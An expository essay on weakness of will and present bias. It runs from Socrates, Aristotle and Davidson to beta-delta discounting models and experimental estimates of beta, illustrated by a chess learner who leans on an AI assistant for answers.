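# Akrasia, present bias and the gap between what people aspire to and what they do

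## Akrasia and other ways of acting against one's own aims

Akrasia is a Greek word for lack of self-control. Philosophers use it more narrowly, to mean freely and intentionally doing one thing while judging that another available act would be better. People also act against their own aims in related ways. They save, study and exercise less than they planned, even though they often meant the plan when they made it. Philosophers have argued since Plato about how anyone can knowingly act against their own judgement, while economists and psychologists have measured how far behaviour falls short of intention.

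Suppose Ruth wants to become good at chess. She has a book of puzzles and an AI assistant on her phone, and she has resolved to think about every position for ten minutes before she looks at a solution. Most evenings she lasts about thirty seconds, then asks the assistant for the best move, enjoys the answer and turns the page. The answers are all correct and are what she asked for, but after half a year she plays about as well as she did at the start. Her case raises the questions of what happens to aims like hers when an AI does what she asks at each moment, and whether her desire to improve would be enough to protect them. Much depends on what goes wrong when she gives up, and philosophers have given several incompatible accounts of that.

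### What "wanting" covers

Ruth's *stated aim* is what she says, on reflection, she wants to achieve or become in the long run, which is to be a good chess player. Her *momentary want* is whatever she is most inclined to choose when she acts, and at nine in the evening that is the answer. Both can be genuine, since she could sincerely report them a minute apart.

Economists can avoid this problem by assuming *revealed preference*, the idea that what people choose shows what they want. An observer can then infer Ruth's preferences from her behaviour without relying on what she says. But the philosopher Nora Heinzelmann, writing in the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, points out that the standard economic framework takes it as an axiom that preference, choice and value go together, so within it nobody can choose one thing while valuing another more. Heinzelmann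 imagines a diner who orders dessert while telling her friends that she really prefers a good night's sleep. An economist who keeps to the axioms has to say that she is ordering half-heartedly or that she doesn't mean what she tells her friends.

Besides wanting to work the position out, Ruth may also want to be someone who is keen to work positions out. A desire about one's own desires is called a *second-order desire*, and the best-known example comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug and also wants to stay off it. He wants to act on the desire to abstain, but he takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton" addict, who has the same craving and takes the drug just as often, but does not care which desire he acts on.

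Frankfurt also noticed that a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might wish to feel the craving, in order to understand it, but have no wish to take the drug. Ruth's second-order desire goes further, since she wants her desire to study to determine what she does. Philosophers disagree about whether that gives it any authority over her other desires. Either way, a person can side with one of her desires and still act on another.

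### Socrates' denial and Aristotle's reply

The oldest answer to the puzzle is that nobody ever does what Ruth seems to be doing. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates considers the common opinion that a man can know what is best and yet do something else because pleasure overcomes him, as if his knowledge were a slave that any passion could drag about. Socrates thinks this opinion is incoherent, and he argues against it by substitution.

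Socrates first gets agreement that people call some pleasures bad only because of the pains that follow, such as disease and poverty, and call some pains good, such as exercise or surgery, only because of the health and relief that follow. So "good" and "pleasant" are two words for the same thing. The sentence "he did what he knew to be bad because pleasure overcame him" then becomes "he did what he knew to be bad because the good overcame him", which is ridiculous. It can only mean that he accepted a greater evil in exchange for a smaller good. Nobody who saw their sizes correctly would do that, so he must have seen them wrongly. Socrates holds that pleasures and pains, like visible objects, look larger when they are near, and that an art of measurement that corrects for distance would save us. Plato has him conclude that being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree", and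 that no one willingly goes after what he even *thinks* to be bad.

On this account, Ruth miscalculates at nine o'clock rather than acting against her judgement. The answer looks more valuable to her than mastery because it is close and mastery is months away.

The argument depends heavily on its first step. If being good at chess matters to Ruth for reasons other than pleasure, the substitution fails. Socrates all but admits this when he invites his imaginary opponents to name some other good and they can't. Even if we grant his point about pleasure, the argument also depends on the disputed assumption that people always choose what they judge to be the larger amount. His remark about nearness has held up better, and a later version of it survives in economics as present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now.

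Aristotle thought that experience contradicted the theory that people act akratically out of ignorance. In *Nicomachean Ethics* Book 7, he observes that the akratic person does not think the act good until passion takes hold, and regrets it afterwards. Later in Book 7, he uses this regret to distinguish the akratic person from the profligate, who pursues the pleasure of the moment on principle and regrets nothing. So if the akratic person acts from ignorance, it must be an odd sort of ignorance that comes and goes.

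Aristotle's explanation is that "knowing" has more than one sense, since a person can have knowledge without using it, as a geometer does while asleep. Action also requires two kinds of premise, a general one and one about the thing in front of her. Someone who holds that all sweet things should be tasted, and sees that this is sweet, will taste it at once if nothing stops her. She may also hold a general rule against tasting. But when appetite is present, she combines the thought that sweet things are pleasant with the sight of the sweet thing, and tastes it without using the rule. She has the rule only in the way that someone asleep, mad or drunk has knowledge. Even if she recites it, Aristotle would not count this as evidence that she is using her knowledge, because drunk men can recite the verses of Empedocles. The same applies to Ruth when she murmurs "I really shouldn't" as she types.

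Aristotle then concedes a good deal to Socrates. He decides that passion drags about only knowledge of the particular case, so what Socrates was trying to establish turns out to be right. This allows that people can act against knowledge that is dormant, but leaves it doubtful whether anyone acts against what they see clearly at the time. Aristotle also divides akratic people into the impetuous, who don't stop to deliberate, and the weak, who deliberate but don't stand by the result. His comparison with drunkenness suits the impetuous better than the weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) quotes a counterexample from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who helps himself to two segments of an ice cream pudding that had been cut into one segment per guest at a college dinner. He doesn't snatch or lose control, and he remarks that people often give in to temptation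 "with calm and even with finesse".

### Davidson's three principles

The modern debate starts from *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, a 1970 essay by Donald Davidson. *On Two Solutions to Akrasia* (Berkich, 2006) sets out Davidson's argument step by step. Davidson separated the problem from pleasure and morality. In one of his examples, a man lying in bed judges that it would be better, all things considered, to stay there and sleep, but he gets up to brush his teeth. The act is akratic because he does it intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to him, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered.

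The trouble is that three claims, each hard to deny, seem unable to be true together:

1. If a person wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes herself free to do either, then *a* is what she will do if she intentionally does one of them.
2. If she judges that *a* would be better than *b*, she wants to do *a* more.
3. Akratic actions exist.

Ruth judges that working the position out is better than asking for the answer, so by the second claim she wants to work it out more than she wants to ask. She believes that she could do either, so by the first claim, if she intentionally does one of them, she will work it out. But she intentionally asks for the answer, which the first two claims rule out.

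Each of the three claims is hard to reject. Without the first, it is hard to say what "wanting more" means. Without the second, thinking about what would be best has no closer tie to action than thinking about what would be chic, as the philosopher Michael Bratman put it. The third seems plainly true from ordinary experience, such as staying on the sofa despite judging it better to get up.

R. M. Hare, a moral philosopher writing two decades before Davidson, had rejected the third claim. He held that anyone who sincerely agrees that she ought to do something accepts a command to herself, and that sincerely accepting a command means carrying it out if she can. Someone who doesn't do what she says she ought to do either cannot help herself or is using "ought" in inverted commas, to mean what other people would say she ought to do. It then follows from the meaning of the words that people's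 choices show their values. This is a moral version of revealed preference, and it shares the weakness that no behaviour could count against it.

Davidson tried to keep all three claims by looking harder at "all things considered". Reasons favour acts in a conditional way. *In the light of the cost*, staying home is better than going to Paris; *in the light of the food*, Paris is better. Both can be true at once, so neither on its own entitles anyone to conclude which is better. Davidson wrote such judgements with an operator, *pf* for "prima facie", which ties a verdict to its grounds:

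pf(*a* is better than *b*, *r*)

where *r* is some reason. The verdict cannot simply be detached from the reason and asserted alone. Now let *e* stand for everything that Ruth thinks relevant. The judgement pf(*a* is better than *b*, *e*) is as well-informed as she can make it, and it still has the conditional form. It reports which way her reasons point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a detective who finds that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard and who has not yet concluded that Mustard did it.

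The second of the three claims concerns the unconditional verdict that *a* is better than *b*. According to Davidson, the akratic never reaches that verdict in favour of working the position out. She judges that her reasons taken together favour working it out, but then judges, without qualification, in favour of asking. The two judgements don't contradict each other, so the three claims can all be true. She is still irrational, because she breaks what Davidson called the principle of continence, which requires people to do whatever they judge best after weighing all the relevant reasons they have. She can break it because it is a rule of good reasoning, not a law of logic.

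Bratman objects with the example of Sam, who is well into a bottle of wine the night before he needs a clear head. A friend points out that Sam's reasons for abstaining are much stronger than his reasons for drinking, and asks how he can have decided that drinking is best. Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Davidson has to hold that Sam has reached only the conditional judgement, yet nothing in the story suggests that Sam is waiting for more evidence. He seems to have reached the unconditional judgement that abstaining is best and to be drinking anyway. Berkich, borrowing a term from David Pears, calls this "last-ditch akrasia", which Davidson's theory rules out.

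A defender could repeat Hare's move and say that Sam's drinking is better evidence of his verdict than his words are, but this saves the theory by dismissing what Sam says. Most philosophers after Davidson have sided with Bratman on this point, and some have loosened the second claim instead. Alfred Mele argues that the strength of a want can be out of proportion to the value a person places on its object, commonly because the reward is close at hand. This describes Ruth's evenings well, but a want strong enough to move her against everything she thinks begins to look like something that happens to her.

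### Weakness of will without akrasia

Richard Holton thinks the whole discussion has been about the wrong failure. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) describes a man who is convinced by all the arguments that he should give up meat but goes on eating it. He is akratic in either of two cases. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and given in to a steak each time, he is also weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop, his behaviour is strange and perhaps blameworthy, but "weak-willed" seems the wrong word for it.

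Only the first man has a resolution, which for Holton is an intention that a person forms partly to defeat contrary desires she expects to feel later. Weakness of will is then unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat. Some such revisions are reasonable. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and drinks after one because the thirst is terrible, isn't weak, since holding out would be mere stubbornness.

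A person is akratic when she acts against what she judges best at the time, whereas she is weak-willed in Holton's sense when she acts against a plan she made earlier, whatever she now thinks best. A later desire can overturn an earlier plan without paradox, so the interesting question is how anyone ever keeps a plan. Holton answers that people keep resolutions mainly by declining to reconsider them. Reconsidering a resolution means suspending it, and people under temptation seldom return to a resolution they have suspended.

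Holton's evidence includes the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could ring a bell at any time for one cookie or get two by waiting for an adult to come in. Children who could see the cookies were much worse at waiting, whichever reward was in view. Those who waited well covered their eyes, sang to themselves or, in one case, fell asleep. Holton takes this to show that seeing the reward provokes reconsideration. But it might equally make a child want the cookie more, as his opponents would predict. Holton also proposed that willpower tires with use like a muscle. Neil Levy has since reported, in the Brains Blog roundtable, that he lost confidence in a similar view he had held after crucial experiments failed to replicate.

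Holton originally claimed that his account captured what ordinary speakers mean by "weakness of will" and that akrasia was a philosophers' invention. He withdrew this claim after survey experiments. Holton and May (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, found that people apply the phrase by something like family resemblance. People are more likely to use it when someone acts against their own judgement or breaks a resolution, but neither is enough alone, and it also matters whether the act seems morally good or bad. Radoilska (2012), in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*, raises a different objection, that akrasia is the more basic problem and broken resolutions are failed attempts to deal with it. This objection has some merit, since Ruth would hardly have needed her ten-minute rule if she had not already been giving in. Still, either can occur without the other. Yao (2017),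 in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, explores the possibility of acting against one's best judgement in a strong-willed way.

### One evening, five explanations

On Sunday Ruth resolves to spend ten minutes on each position, but at nine on Tuesday she asks for the answer after thirty seconds. There are at least five possible explanations for this.

In the first case, she is akratic. As she types, she thinks it would be better to keep looking at the board, and she could put the phone down.

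In the second case, she thinks the same but could not have stopped, which is compulsion. Frankfurt's unwilling addict belongs here if his craving is irresistible. A rough test is whether a modest incentive would have changed what she did. Levy describes a writer who watches Netflix when she thinks she ought to be working. She would have worked if someone had paid her or if there had been less to watch, and Levy takes this as a sign that she was responding to reasons. If Ruth would have left the phone alone for twenty pounds, compulsion is a poor description of what she did.

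Tappolet's survey, also called *Weakness of Will*, sets out Gary Watson's argument that weak-willed people are no freer than compelled ones. If Ruth didn't resist because she chose not to, or because she thought the effort not worth it, she had changed her mind about what was best. If neither was the case, it seems that she couldn't resist. For Watson, the weak person differs from the compelled one only in lacking a normal capacity for self-control that she ought to have developed. Watson's argument works only if every failure to try comes from a judgement or an incapacity, which someone who believes in last-ditch akrasia will deny.

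In the third story, she forgets her resolution on Tuesday, and would have kept it if a note stuck to the book had reminded her. Forgetting is close to what Aristotle described as having knowledge without using it. This is one reason to doubt that his account explains the more puzzling case, in which someone acts against her judgment while aware of it.

In the fourth case, she has changed her mind. On Monday a strong player convinced her that beginners learn faster by seeing many solutions than by struggling with a few. Even if the advice was bad, she is neither akratic nor, on Holton's account, weak-willed, as long as she wasn't looking for an excuse.

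In the fifth case, Ruth believes in her rule on Sunday and again on Wednesday morning. But at nine on Tuesday night, with the position in front of her and the assistant open, she sincerely thinks that tonight is an exception because it has been a long day and one answer will do no harm. Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, quotes Holton's view that temptation often works by "corrupting one's judgement" rather than overcoming it. Levy sketches a mechanism for such a shift, in which a cue that a reward is available conflicts with the brain's expectation of going without, and the brain resolves the conflict by revising the judgement. He calls the idea speculative and models it on drug addiction. Ruth's lapse is weakness of will in Holton's sense, because the desire that her rule was supposed to defeat changed her mind. It isn't akrasia, because she does what she thinks best at the time.

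According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison McIntyre points out that if akrasia is the more serious kind of irrationality, Ruth can avoid it by persuading herself that she should give in. McIntyre thinks it is usually better to give in while still believing that one shouldn't than to talk oneself into it.

### What a record of behaviour can establish

A researcher who asked Ruth for her plan on Sunday and collected her phone log on Tuesday would have the same two entries in all five stories. Psychologists call the difference between what she planned and what she did the intention–behaviour gap. Most data on people falling short of their aims measure this gap and seldom include what the person judged best at the moment of acting.

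Better studies can help narrow down the explanation by offering money, which helps to separate compulsion from the other possibilities, and by sending reminders, which helps to identify forgetting. Asking again on Wednesday helps to distinguish an honest change of mind, which should last, from a judgement that shifted only for the evening. Akrasia is much harder to separate from such a temporary shift, because the two differ only in what Ruth thought as she typed. Researchers could ask her at that moment, but Levy doubts that introspection can reliably tell such cases apart, since people may report what they ought to do for the sake of health or prudence and mistake this for their overall judgement. The question might also change what she thinks, since on Holton's account even calling a resolution to mind can lead a person to reconsider it.

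Economists can observe and precisely model a preference that reverses as a reward draws near. But Heinzelmann notes that the model describes one preference followed by another, and cannot describe a person who judges that she shouldn't order dessert at the very moment she orders it.

So the size of an intention–behaviour gap doesn't show how many akratic acts occur. There can be more of them than the gap includes, because a person can act against his judgement without ever breaking a plan, as Holton's untroubled meat-eater does at every meal.

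## How delay reverses preferences, and how strong the effect is

On Sunday Ruth prefers ten minutes of thinking to an instant answer, but on Tuesday evening she prefers the instant answer. Economists can model this change without assuming that she forgot or learned anything in between. They assume that she discounts, meaning that she values a reward less the longer she has to wait for it. For almost every way that value could fall as the wait grows, the passage of time alone reverses some of her preferences. The exception is exponential discounting, which has been the standard assumption in economics since the 1930s.

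### Exponential discounting

An exponential discounter multiplies the value of a reward by the same number, δ (delta), for every period of waiting. This number is normally a little below 1. A reward of size A that is D days away is worth

V = A × δ^D

to her today. Take a very impatient person with δ = 0.75 a day, and offer her 50 now or 100 in three days. The 100 is worth 100 × 0.75³ = 42.2 to her, so she takes the 50. Now add ten days to both waits. The values fall to 2.8 for the 50 and 2.4 for the 100, and she still prefers the 50. The extra ten days multiply both values by the same amount, so they can't change which is larger. By the same reasoning, a more patient person who prefers the 100 from ten days away will still prefer it when the day comes.

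Crawford's lecture slides *Present-Bias and Time-Inconsistency I* (2015) list remarks that an exponential discounter would never make, such as "Next month, I'll quit smoking." For such a person, if quitting is worth doing next month, it is worth doing now, other things equal. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1956 that only exponential discounting keeps plans stable in this way, provided that people care about how far off a reward is, not its calendar date.

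Simple arithmetic suggests that people don't discount exponentially. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine someone who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounts exponentially, a pleasure a year away is worth 0.99³⁶⁵, or 0.026, of the same pleasure today. He would then value the pleasure about 40 times more now than next year, which nobody does. A daily preference of 0.1% gives a more believable yearly factor of 0.69, but then he also cares only 0.69 times as much about the eighth year from now as about the seventh. People are noticeably impatient over a day and hardly impatient at all between two distant years, and no single discount factor δ can produce both.

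Richard Thaler found the same pattern in 1981, when he asked people how much money at a later date they would find as good as $15 today. Crawford reports typical answers of $20 in one month and $100 in ten years, which imply discount rates of about 345% and 19% a year.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Psychologists who studied animals in the 1960s and 1970s proposed a different curve, and the psychiatrist George Ainslie became the best-known advocate of applying it to human lapses of will. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A at a delay of D is worth

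V = A / (1 + kD)

where a larger k means more impatience. Let k be 0.5 a day, and offer the same two rewards. The 50 is available now and keeps its full value. The 100 is three days away and is worth 100 / (1 + 1.5) = 40, so the 50 wins. With ten days added to both, the 50 is worth 50 / (1 + 5) = 8.3 and the 100 is worth 100 / (1 + 6.5) = 13.3, so the 100 wins.

The ranking reverses because each extra day matters less the further away it is. Waiting one day instead of none cuts a reward's value by a third, while waiting eleven days instead of ten cuts it by about 8%. When both rewards are far off, the three extra days make little difference, so this person prefers the larger one. The two are worth the same to her, 33.3 each, when the smaller one is exactly a day away. Until then she sincerely plans to wait for the 100, but after that she prefers the smaller reward.

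Socrates would have called this an error of measurement, whereas economists have usually treated it as a change in what she prefers.

### The beta–delta model

Most economists now use a simpler formula, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak wrote down in 1968 and David Laibson made popular in the 1990s. A reward that is available now keeps its full value, and a reward any number of periods away is worth

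V = A × β × δ^D

so that everything later than now takes an extra cut of the same proportion. With β (beta) equal to 1, this is exponential discounting. With β below 1, the person is present-biased.

Suppose an evening's practice takes 6 units of effort from Ruth and gives her 8 units of benefit the next day, and she can't make up an evening she has skipped. Set δ to 1, so that she has no ordinary impatience, and β to 0.7. On Monday, the effort and benefit of Tuesday's practice are both in the future, so β applies to both and the session is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4. She plans to do it. On Tuesday evening, the effort is immediate and β applies only to the benefit, so the session is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4. She skips it. Wednesday's session now looks as attractive as Tuesday's did the day before, so she plans to start on Wednesday. She keeps planning to practise the next day and never does.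 With a β of 0.87, the session would be worth 0.87 × 8 − 6 = 0.96 on the evening itself, and she would do it.

The general rule follows in two steps. Write c for the cost and b for the benefit, and keep δ at 1. Ahead of time, she wants to do the task if β(b − c) is positive, which requires only that b be greater than c. On the day, she does it only if βb is greater than c, or in other words if b/c is greater than 1/β. Her plan therefore fails when

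1 < b/c < 1/β.

If β is 0.7, the upper limit is 1.43, so the practice session's ratio of 8/6 = 1.33 falls inside the range. If β is 0.87, the limit is 1.15, and the session's ratio is above it. The same range applies to temptations. If asking for the answer gives Ruth some pleasure now and does her some harm later, she resolves to resist whenever the harm is greater than the pleasure, and she gives in whenever the harm is less than 1/β times the pleasure.

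These limits apply to things that have to happen on a particular day. A single task with no deadline, such as joining a chess club, is easier to put off. Suppose it has the same cost of 6 and benefit of 8. Someone with a β of 0.87 values doing it today at 0.96 and doing it tomorrow at 0.87 × 2 = 1.74. If she trusts herself to do it tomorrow, she will wait, and tomorrow she will face the same choice. When waiting carries no penalty, even a slight present bias can make a naïve person postpone such a task forever. In this literature, "naïve" means unaware that she will be just as biased tomorrow.

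The hyperbolic and beta–delta models differ over when preferences change. The hyperbolic discounter's preference shifted gradually and reversed at least a day before the smaller reward arrived. In the beta–delta model, the preference doesn't change until the reward or the effort becomes immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer the beta–delta model. They argue that when experimenters delay both rewards and find little departure from exponential discounting, the result favours a bias towards the present over a smooth hyperbolic curve, but they concede that few researchers have compared the two formulas directly.

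The choice of formula makes a large difference for an aim as distant as Ruth's. With δ close to 1, the beta–delta model discounts a benefit six months away hardly more than one tomorrow. The hyperbola with k at 0.5 a day would divide the value of the six-month benefit by about 90.

### Choices made in advance and on the spot

If people are present-biased, they should choose differently for next week than for now. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested this with snacks in 1998. According to Crawford, the overwhelming majority of their subjects picked a healthy snack when choosing for the following week and an unhealthy one when choosing what to eat straight away.

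A year later, Read and two colleagues had people choose among 24 films, some light, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and others more demanding, such as *Schindler's List*. When people chose for the same night, 66% took a light film. The figure was 37% for the following Tuesday and 29% for the Tuesday after that. Most of the change comes between tonight and next week, and the second week adds little, which is roughly what we would expect if people gave special weight to the present.

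Samuel McClure and colleagues found a similar shift with delays of only minutes. They made their subjects very thirsty and offered them fruit juice. Given a choice between juice now and twice as much in five minutes, 60% took the juice now. When the choice was between juice in 20 minutes and twice as much in 25, only 30% took the smaller amount.

Craving can have its own effect, which is easy to confuse with that of delay. In another experiment that Crawford describes, researchers asked 13 long-term heroin addicts how much they would pay for an extra dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Those who had just received their scheduled dose would pay $50 for an extra one that day and $35 for one five days later. Those still waiting for their dose would pay $75 and $60. Immediacy added $15 in both groups, and being deprived added $25 whether the extra dose was for that day or for later. The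 sample is tiny, but the result suggests that some lapses that look like present bias come from choosing while hungry or tired.

In the film and juice experiments, people also had different preferences for different dates, but this does not show that anyone abandoned a plan. To show that, researchers have to ask the same people twice about the same day.

### Measuring β with work and with money

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, tested this with dull work. Over seven weeks, subjects at Berkeley transcribed lines of blurred Greek letters and completed rows of Tetris, at a little under a minute per task. In week 1 they divided tasks between week 2 and week 3. Each task moved out of week 2 added between half a task and one and a half tasks to week 3, depending on the exchange rate offered. In week 2, with the earlier batch due that day, they divided the tasks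 again without seeing their first answers. The experimenters then picked one of each subject's divisions at random, and the subject had to carry it out.

The 80 subjects in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they chose a week ahead and 24.1 when they chose on the day. This drop of about 9% corresponds to a β of 0.89 and amounts to little more than two minutes of work. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) found a slightly stronger effect when they offered 100 people various wages for transcription. Their participants chose 10 to 12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gave a β of 0.83.

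The Berkeley subjects also divided sums of $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, and received any immediate share in cash. Their β for money was 0.97. An individual's β for money was almost uncorrelated with her β for work (−0.05).

The effect should be weaker with money. As O'Donoghue and Rabin stress, discounting concerns when people enjoy or suffer things, and nobody has to spend $20 on the day it arrives. Someone with savings or credit should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates and then spend when she likes, however present-biased she is. She can't use saving or borrowing to change when she experiences the effort of a task such as transcribing Greek.

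Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies and give more weight to the precise ones, have estimated β. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates from 28 articles in which participants divided a budget between two dates. The averages were 0.98 to 0.99 for money and 0.88 to 0.91 for effort. The less precise estimates tended to show stronger bias, which suggests that researchers sometimes leave imprecise results unreported when they show no bias. Two methods of correcting for this gave 0.90 and 0.93 for effort. A third, which extrapolates to a study with perfect precision, gave 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias. The estimates for effort came from only nine studies, too few to show which correction is most reliable.

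*Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) covers 81 estimates from 62 papers, with no restriction on the method of measurement. The average for money was 0.82, or 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.92) after correction for selective reporting. The average for other rewards, such as food, effort and health, was 0.66, but it comes from 13 estimates and its interval runs from 0.51 to 0.85. The median estimate for money was 0.96, so a minority of very low values pulls the average down.

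The two teams' estimates for money differ mainly because they included different kinds of experiment. When Cheung and colleagues looked only at studies in which people divided a budget, they also got 0.98. But half of all their estimates came from choice lists, in which people choose repeatedly between a sooner sum and a later one. The difference between the methods was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for other features of the studies, including who took part. Students showed less present bias than the general adult population, and Cheung and colleagues suggest that people who sign up for a laboratory session and arrive on time may have better self-control than most. If so, the Berkeley figures understate present bias in the general public.

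### Distrust and shortage of cash

A person might take a smaller payment now because she doubts that the researcher will deliver the larger one later, or because collecting it may mean another trip. If both payments lie in the future, both are only promises, so she may as well choose the larger. Her preference can therefore reverse without any present bias.

Experimenters have tried to remove doubt about whether later payments will arrive. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger gave their subjects a business card to use if a payment failed to arrive, and split the participation fee so that some money came on both dates whatever people chose. Present bias over money almost vanished in their study and in others that took similar care. But across the studies that Imai and colleagues compiled, those with precautions against uncertain payment showed, if anything, more present bias, although this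 result depended on what else the analysis took into account.

Distrust can't explain the results for effort. Everyone who finished the Berkeley experiment received the same $100 in week 7, however they had divided the work, so doubts about payment gave them no reason to divide it differently in week 2. Distrust doesn't explain the snack choices either, because someone choosing what to eat now could have either snack immediately.

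A shortage of cash is another possible explanation. Dean (2022), in *Temptation and Self Control*, lists income shocks among the problems with money experiments. Someone whose rent is due on Friday has a good reason to take $50 today over $60 next month, but no such reason to take $50 in a year over $60 a month after that. Her answers would look like present bias even if she discounted exponentially.

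Participants in the transcription experiment could not ease a shortage of cash by putting off the transcription of Greek letters, but a shortage of time might have led them to postpone it. If people predict their coming weeks correctly on average, though, unexpectedly busy and unexpectedly quiet weeks should be about equally common, and their effects should cancel out. The average choice would shift only if people regularly failed to foresee how busy they would be.

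Present bias can also cause shortages. Jesse Shapiro found in 2005 that the calorie intake of American food-stamp recipients fell by 10 to 15% over the month between deliveries. Crawford notes that an exponential discounter would need a yearly discount factor of 0.23 to eat this way, while a daily β of 0.91 with no other impatience produces the same decline. Households that gave more impatient answers to hypothetical questions were also more likely to run out of food. That fits present bias, but being short of food may have made them answer impatiently.

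### Uncertainty

Even people who trust the experimenter may place extra value on certainty. Augenblick and colleagues describe an experiment in which Andreoni and Sprenger offered a certain sooner payment and a later one with an 80% chance of arriving. Subjects preferred the sooner payment. When the chances were lowered to 50% for the sooner payment and 40% for the later one, keeping their ratio the same, subjects became more patient. Since the present is usually certain and the future usually isn't, a preference for certainty can look like present bias in choices about money.

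In Reddinger (2025), workers divided thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days in advance and once when the work was imminent. They showed far more present bias when their choice was certain to take effect. This suggests that certainty makes immediacy more tempting, and that the common practice of carrying out one randomly chosen decision hides some of the bias. In the Berkeley experiment, each division a subject made on the day in week 2 had only a 9% chance of being carried out.

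Uncertainty explains the film choices less well. A person is equally likely to see whichever film she picks for next Tuesday, so the risk of missing it gives her no reason to prefer the demanding one.

### The difficulty of valuing delayed rewards

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, argue that much of what looks like hyperbolic discounting of money is due to errors in arithmetic. They asked people to value delayed sums, such as $50 in twelve months, and "shrunk" sums, such as $50 reduced by 4% twelve times. The correct answer to the second question is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60. The shrunk sums were payable immediately, so impatience has no bearing on their value. Yet people undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times. When they fitted the beta–delta model to these answers, Enke, Graeber and Oprea recovered the correct δ of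 0.96 together with a β of 0.85.

The curve appears because people respond too little to the number of steps. If $50 shrinks by 4% at each step, it is worth $48 after one step and $1.62 after 84. Someone who finds the calculation hard and gives a middling answer to both questions puts the first value too low and the second too high. An economist who reads those answers as preferences will conclude that the person is very impatient about short delays and patient about long ones.

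Other results support this. Across 500 people, answers to the shrinking questions had a correlation of 0.34 with answers to the matching questions about delay. People who expressed some doubt about their valuations had a β of 0.72, compared with 0.87 for people who expressed none. When the researchers wrote amounts as arithmetic, such as "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" for $40, and set a time limit, the curve became more hyperbolic. Most of the choices about delayed money were hypothetical, but choices over real food-delivery vouchers showed the same link with doubt.

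Difficulty therefore accounts well for answers like those Thaler collected, with rates of 345% and 19%. It may also explain why choice lists tend to give lower values of β than divided budgets. But it doesn't explain a reversal between two dates that stay the same distance apart. When Enke and colleagues delayed both payments by several months, people became slightly more patient, by about 4 percentage points a year. In the shrinking version, the equivalent change made them look slightly less patient. The true reversal was also much smaller than the fitted values of β had implied.

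This objection doesn't apply to the effort experiments, for the same reason. In both weeks, subjects divided the same tasks between the same two dates, which were a week apart, at the same exchange rates. Someone who finds the problem hard should find it about as hard both times, and her confusion gives her no reason to assign less work to week 2 once that week arrives. So Socrates' idea that people are bad at measuring fits the choice lists better than it fits changes of mind when the work is due.

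### Which plans a bias of this size defeats

The range derived earlier, 1 < b/c < 1/β, turns each estimate of β into a prediction about which plans will fail.

| Estimate | β | A plan fails if its benefit exceeds its cost by less than |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, Imai and colleagues, two of three corrections | 0.90–0.93 | 8–11% |
| Effort, Augenblick and colleagues | 0.89 | 13% |
| Effort, Augenblick and Rabin | 0.83 | 20% |
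| Money, Cheung and colleagues, corrected | 0.87 | 15% |
| Food, effort and health, Cheung and colleagues | 0.66 | 52% |

On most of these figures, present bias overturns only plans that were barely worth making. Suppose a practice session takes 10 units of effort and eventually brings Ruth 11 units of benefit. With a β of 0.87, she values the benefit at only 9.6 when the evening comes, so she skips the session. By her own long-run reckoning, she loses 1 unit. If she skips 180 sessions, she loses 180 units, equal to the effort of eighteen sessions, though no single evening would have struck her as a serious mistake. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that a researcher who treats a month of small daily lapses as a single decision will greatly overestimate the person's impatience.

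If each session is worth 20 to her, though, Ruth would still go with any of the averages in the table. Individuals vary a good deal. Augenblick and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.20 around a mean β of 0.91 for effort, although some of that spread must be measurement error. But Ruth would need a β below 0.5 to skip a session worth twice the effort it takes. Unless she is that unusual, either the sessions are worth less to her than she says, or something besides present bias is keeping her from them.

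## Gym memberships and mistaken forecasts of one's own behaviour

Ruth's β describes what she does when an evening arrives, but not what she expects to do. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) represents this expectation with β̂ (beta-hat), the β a person believes she will have in future. Ruth is *sophisticated* if β̂ equals β, so that she predicts her own lapses correctly. She is *naïve* if β̂ equals 1, so that she expects to carry out whatever she now plans. She is *partially naïve* if β̂ is between β and 1, so that she expects temptation but underestimates it.

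### Why a cheap task never gets done

Suppose Ruth pays $2.50 a day for an online chess course that she no longer opens. To cancel it she has to find an old password and write an email, which is tedious enough that she would pay $10 to avoid it. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 1. If she cancels today, the effort counts for the full $10. Waiting until tomorrow means the same effort plus another $2.50 in fees, but because both lie in the future, they count today for only 0.7 × $12.50 = $8.75, so she prefers to wait. If she is naïve, she is sure that she will cancel tomorrow, but the next day she makes the same comparison and waits again. After a year she has paid $912.50 in fees.

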